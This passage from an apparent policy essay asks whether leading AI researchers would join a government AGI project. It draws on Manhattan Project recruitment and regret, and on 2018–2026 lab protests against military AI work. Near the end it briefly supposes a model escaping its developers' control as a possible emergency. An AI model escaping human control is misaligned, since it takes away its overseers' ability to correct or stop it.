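Tech Force has had a slower start than OPM hoped. Kupor (2026) reports in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that by June 2026 it had hired about 200 people, and that the first recruit to come directly from a partner company had only just arrived. The Justice Department's opinion was then only three months old, and modernising government software is much less exciting than building superintelligence. Still, it is a little discouraging that a scheme designed to let people keep their shares had drawn so few people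 directly from its partner companies.

Hardly anyone has replied to Aschenbrenner about pay. Kupor comes closest to saying that lower pay would deter people. He argues that even $253,100 has not kept pace with what private employers offer for certain exceptional skills, though he was mainly making the case for paying investment professionals more. Dean Ball predicts in AI Frontiers that engineers would choose a start-up over rural North Dakota. His point is about location, but start-ups are a real alternative. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found an AI company, 凤凰网 reports. People like that can turn down a government salary without going back to their old employer.

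Harris and Harris lean toward yes, remarking that many frontier researchers treat the work as a calling. Fore writes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, and its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But the founders would still have billions of dollars, and they can choose the causes they support.

A less famous departure may be better evidence. 凤凰网 reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, about ten weeks before the company went public, because they feared that Anthropic and its rivals were racing to build something they might not be able to control. Money evidently wasn't enough to make that person stay. But someone who would leave Anthropic for that reason might well refuse to join The Project for the same reason.

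## Would patriotism and a sense of mission bring them in?

Many people at the labs already believe they are building the most important technology in history, and some took their jobs for that reason. Those who also expect superintelligence within a few years have an unusual reason to put up with a guarded site, because otherwise others will decide how it turns out without them. Researchers who worry about safety may feel this most, since less careful people would do the work if they stayed away.

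A visible threat can also change what seems reasonable. Few American physicists in 1938 would have agreed to live behind a fence while the army read their letters, but by the end of the war hundreds had done it. Aschenbrenner's case only requires researchers to think that The Project matters enormously and will go ahead with or without them, even if they aren't especially patriotic.

The government could also close off the alternatives to joining. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Read literally, the act might let a president monopolise the computing power needed to train the largest models. That would in effect ban anyone outside the government's project from training them, without nationalising any company. Experts disagree about how feasible this is,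 especially without support from Congress or the courts. Aschenbrenner mentioned the same law to Patel in passing.

### How Oppenheimer got his physicists

Recruiting for the Manhattan Project was harder than Aschenbrenner's brief mention of it suggests. When Oppenheimer began hiring for Los Alamos, he could not tell people what the work was, where they would live or how long it would last. In January 1943, according to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Oppenheimer reported that only one of the men he had approached had agreed to come: Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist then working on radar.

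The army was a major sticking point. Groves wanted the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer had agreed. Bacher, Isidor Rabi and two colleagues got him to admit this at a New York hotel and were horrified. They argued that a military laboratory would have to follow orders even on scientific questions. Oppenheimer warned his superiors that physicists stuck together and that some who had already said yes might back out. Groves gave way, at least for the first year. Under the terms set out in a letter, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces, recruits would start as civilians and need not accept a commission later. Bacher joined and handed in a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military, which it never did.

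So even during a world war, the physicists bargained as a group and got better terms than the government first offered. AI researchers could do the same, and the security rules Aschenbrenner lists might be open to negotiation.

Oppenheimer tried to recruit 33 physicists and got 15. At that rate, The Project would have to approach 660 people to fill 300 places. But not all of the other 18 refused. Ernest Lawrence wouldn't release Franz Kurie from his Berkeley laboratory, and employers could hardly hold people back like that if the labs had merged. Los Alamos built the bomb with fewer than half of the physicists on Oppenheimer's list, which suggests that a project like this can succeed even if many eminent people refuse to join.

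A few physicists refused on principle. Rabi told Oppenheimer that he didn't want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction. He kept working on radar, though he consulted for Los Alamos. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team and said she would have nothing to do with a bomb.

Patriotism seems rarely to have been the main motive of those who joined the Manhattan Project. Many, including Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, were refugees from Nazi Europe and feared that German physicists would build an atomic bomb first. A participant writing in Physics Today (1967) remembered the fear of such a weapon in evil hands, but also the attraction of "taming an essentially cosmic process".

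Colleagues mattered too. Robert Wilson's group at Princeton had just lost its project and become, in Wilson's words, "a research team without a problem", so they all signed up together. Researchers whose labs merged into The Project might be in a similar position.

Others joined because of Oppenheimer himself. In interviews collected by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Robert Christy recalls being "delighted" when Oppenheimer asked him, and John Manley says Oppenheimer was adept at using people but "made you feel good about being used by him". *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) found that many of the scientists attributed the laboratory's success to his personal qualities. Aschenbrenner says only that whoever leads The Project needs to be good. It is hard to think of anyone who could attract researchers as Oppenheimer did. The obvious candidates run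 rival companies, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders.

By the end of 1944 the fear of a German bomb had gone, but almost everyone stayed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds at that point. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the colleagues who shared his doubts stayed most often because they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

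An emergency may therefore only need to last long enough for people to join. That would make The Project easier to staff, but it is rather alarming. Security officials also made it hard for Rotblat's departure to prompt others. They produced a file accusing him of spying, which he easily refuted, and then insisted that he not tell anyone why he was leaving.

### Would they regret it?

Patel objected that many of the people who built the bomb came to regret it. Aschenbrenner replied that they regretted the technology rather than the project, and that the technology would have arrived regardless. When Patel returned to the subject half an hour later, Aschenbrenner said, "I think they were wrong to regret it." He argued that a world war followed by a cold war had made the bomb inevitable. He also argued that things had turned out well considering how badly they might have gone, since the United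 States led, only a few great powers had the weapons, and other countries got help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not building them.

Some of the unease was about the Manhattan Project itself, or at least about who controlled it, though he may be right that somebody would have built the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms, but it never reached him. The scientists had made the weapon and had almost no say in what happened to it. Researchers at The Project would give up much the same control, and Aschenbrenner thinks they should.

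Regret was far from universal. Thorpe and Shapin quote one participant who said "Now we're all sons of bitches" and another who felt great pride. Many remembered Los Alamos as the best time of their lives. But Wilson, who had brought his whole team, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked out when Germany surrendered.

AI researchers know that some Manhattan Project scientists came to regret their work. Someone who expects to regret joining The Project may refuse, even if Aschenbrenner thinks the regret would be a mistake. But knowing the history may do little to stop people from repeating it. Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he wouldn't do the same again.

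### Would the same appeal work now?

AI researchers resemble the Los Alamos physicists in some ways. They are a small, fairly young group who mostly know each other, and many of them think they are in a race for something decisive.

The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is that it recruited during a war. Japan had attacked the United States and Germany had declared war on it, so a young physicist who turned down Los Alamos would probably have done other war work or faced the draft. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will see an emergency even without a major war, but a researcher who said no in peacetime could go on living normally. The physicists also mostly came from universities and other war laboratories, rather than from companies that competed with each other for customers.

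The Nazi threat was personal for many of the refugees, who didn't have to love America to want Hitler to lose. Some Chinese-born researchers in the United States may feel that way about Xi Jinping, but probably not many, and those who do may have parents in China to think about. One online critic, who doubts that AGI is near, complained that Aschenbrenner's essays were so focused on America that they risked alienating researchers elsewhere from AI safety. That could be a problem for a project that needs foreign-born talent, though the patriotic appeal evidently works on Aschenbrenner, who is a German immigrant.

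Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner was sincere but somewhat overdid the talk of patriotism and the Constitution. He took the essays to be partly rhetoric for people in national security. If so, Aschenbrenner's language may be better evidence of how to persuade officials than of how to persuade researchers.

Another reader agreed with much of the timeline but disliked the suggestion that the coolest and most elite people would end up at The Project, and suspected that Aschenbrenner was spreading his prediction to make it come true. That's a fair complaint about his reasoning, but it also suggests why the appeal might work. Ambitious people who aren't very patriotic may still hate to be left out if everyone important is joining.

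Some safety researchers reject the mission itself. Several people who replied to the essays accepted that superintelligence could be close, but concluded that governments should agree to stop anyone from building it. They would see it as their duty to refuse to join. The number of researchers who joined could therefore depend heavily on the kind of emergency. If Chinese spies stole a leading model, more might join. If a model escaped its developers' control, some would join to help make the next one safer, but others would want no further part in the work.

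### What happened when the Pentagon asked

Lab employees have sometimes protested against working for the American military. In the best-known case, in 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That spring about 300 of Google DeepMind's roughly 2,000 British staff sought to join a union, partly because of the company's defence work, and at least five people resigned.

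In June 2025 four technology executives volunteered for the Army Reserve, joining as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. McGrew's decision is the most relevant, because he had been OpenAI's chief research officer. But the reservists serve for only about 120 hours a year and keep their civilian jobs, so they gave up very little compared with what researchers would give up to join the Project Aschenbrenner has in mind.

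The largest dispute began in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which was already doing classified work, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to hold to the same limits. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and over 60 at OpenAI had signed. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and OpenAI made its own deal.

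Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She said AI had an important role in national security, but surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. When Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's then chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported it in a court filing.

These numbers are small compared with the companies' total staff, and signing a letter is much easier than resigning. The protesters were also mostly objecting to particular uses of AI, not to all defence work. Aschenbrenner could therefore still be right, because researchers might join if the government accepted some limits, much as Bacher joined once Groves had dropped the plan for uniforms. But the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on limits, so researchers would have good reason to doubt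 its promises.

### Has the emergency arrived?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that discovering Chinese spies in the labs could help trigger The Project. In 2025, Harris and Harris already thought China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They also note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". By December 2026, the government had become much more involved in AI but had not taken up that recommendation.

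Its main steps came in June. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

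This shows that officials now see advanced models as a security matter, which is part of what Aschenbrenner predicted. But they are controlling who can use finished models, while the companies still decide what to build and who builds it. There is no sign of a merged project. The labs still compete for customers and staff, and Trump's Super Intelligence Force has not changed that.

A secret project is possible in principle, but it would be hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would reveal less today, since the labs already keep their best methods secret. But if several hundred well-known researchers left San Francisco at once, their friends and investors would notice.

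So the emergency that Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on may have partly arrived. Officials are worried enough to delay a release, but nobody has asked the leading researchers to move to the desert, so we don't yet know whether they would agree. On his timetable, the government has until 2028 to ask them.

By then The Project may not need many top researchers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't mean that Claude replaced a quarter of the researchers, because people may take on more projects.

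Still, if the share keeps growing at close to that rate, The Project might need only a few dozen people who can choose what to work on and tell whether the machines' results are sound. Those people could demand very favorable terms. Most other researchers would have little leverage, including those who hoped to stop The Project by refusing to join.
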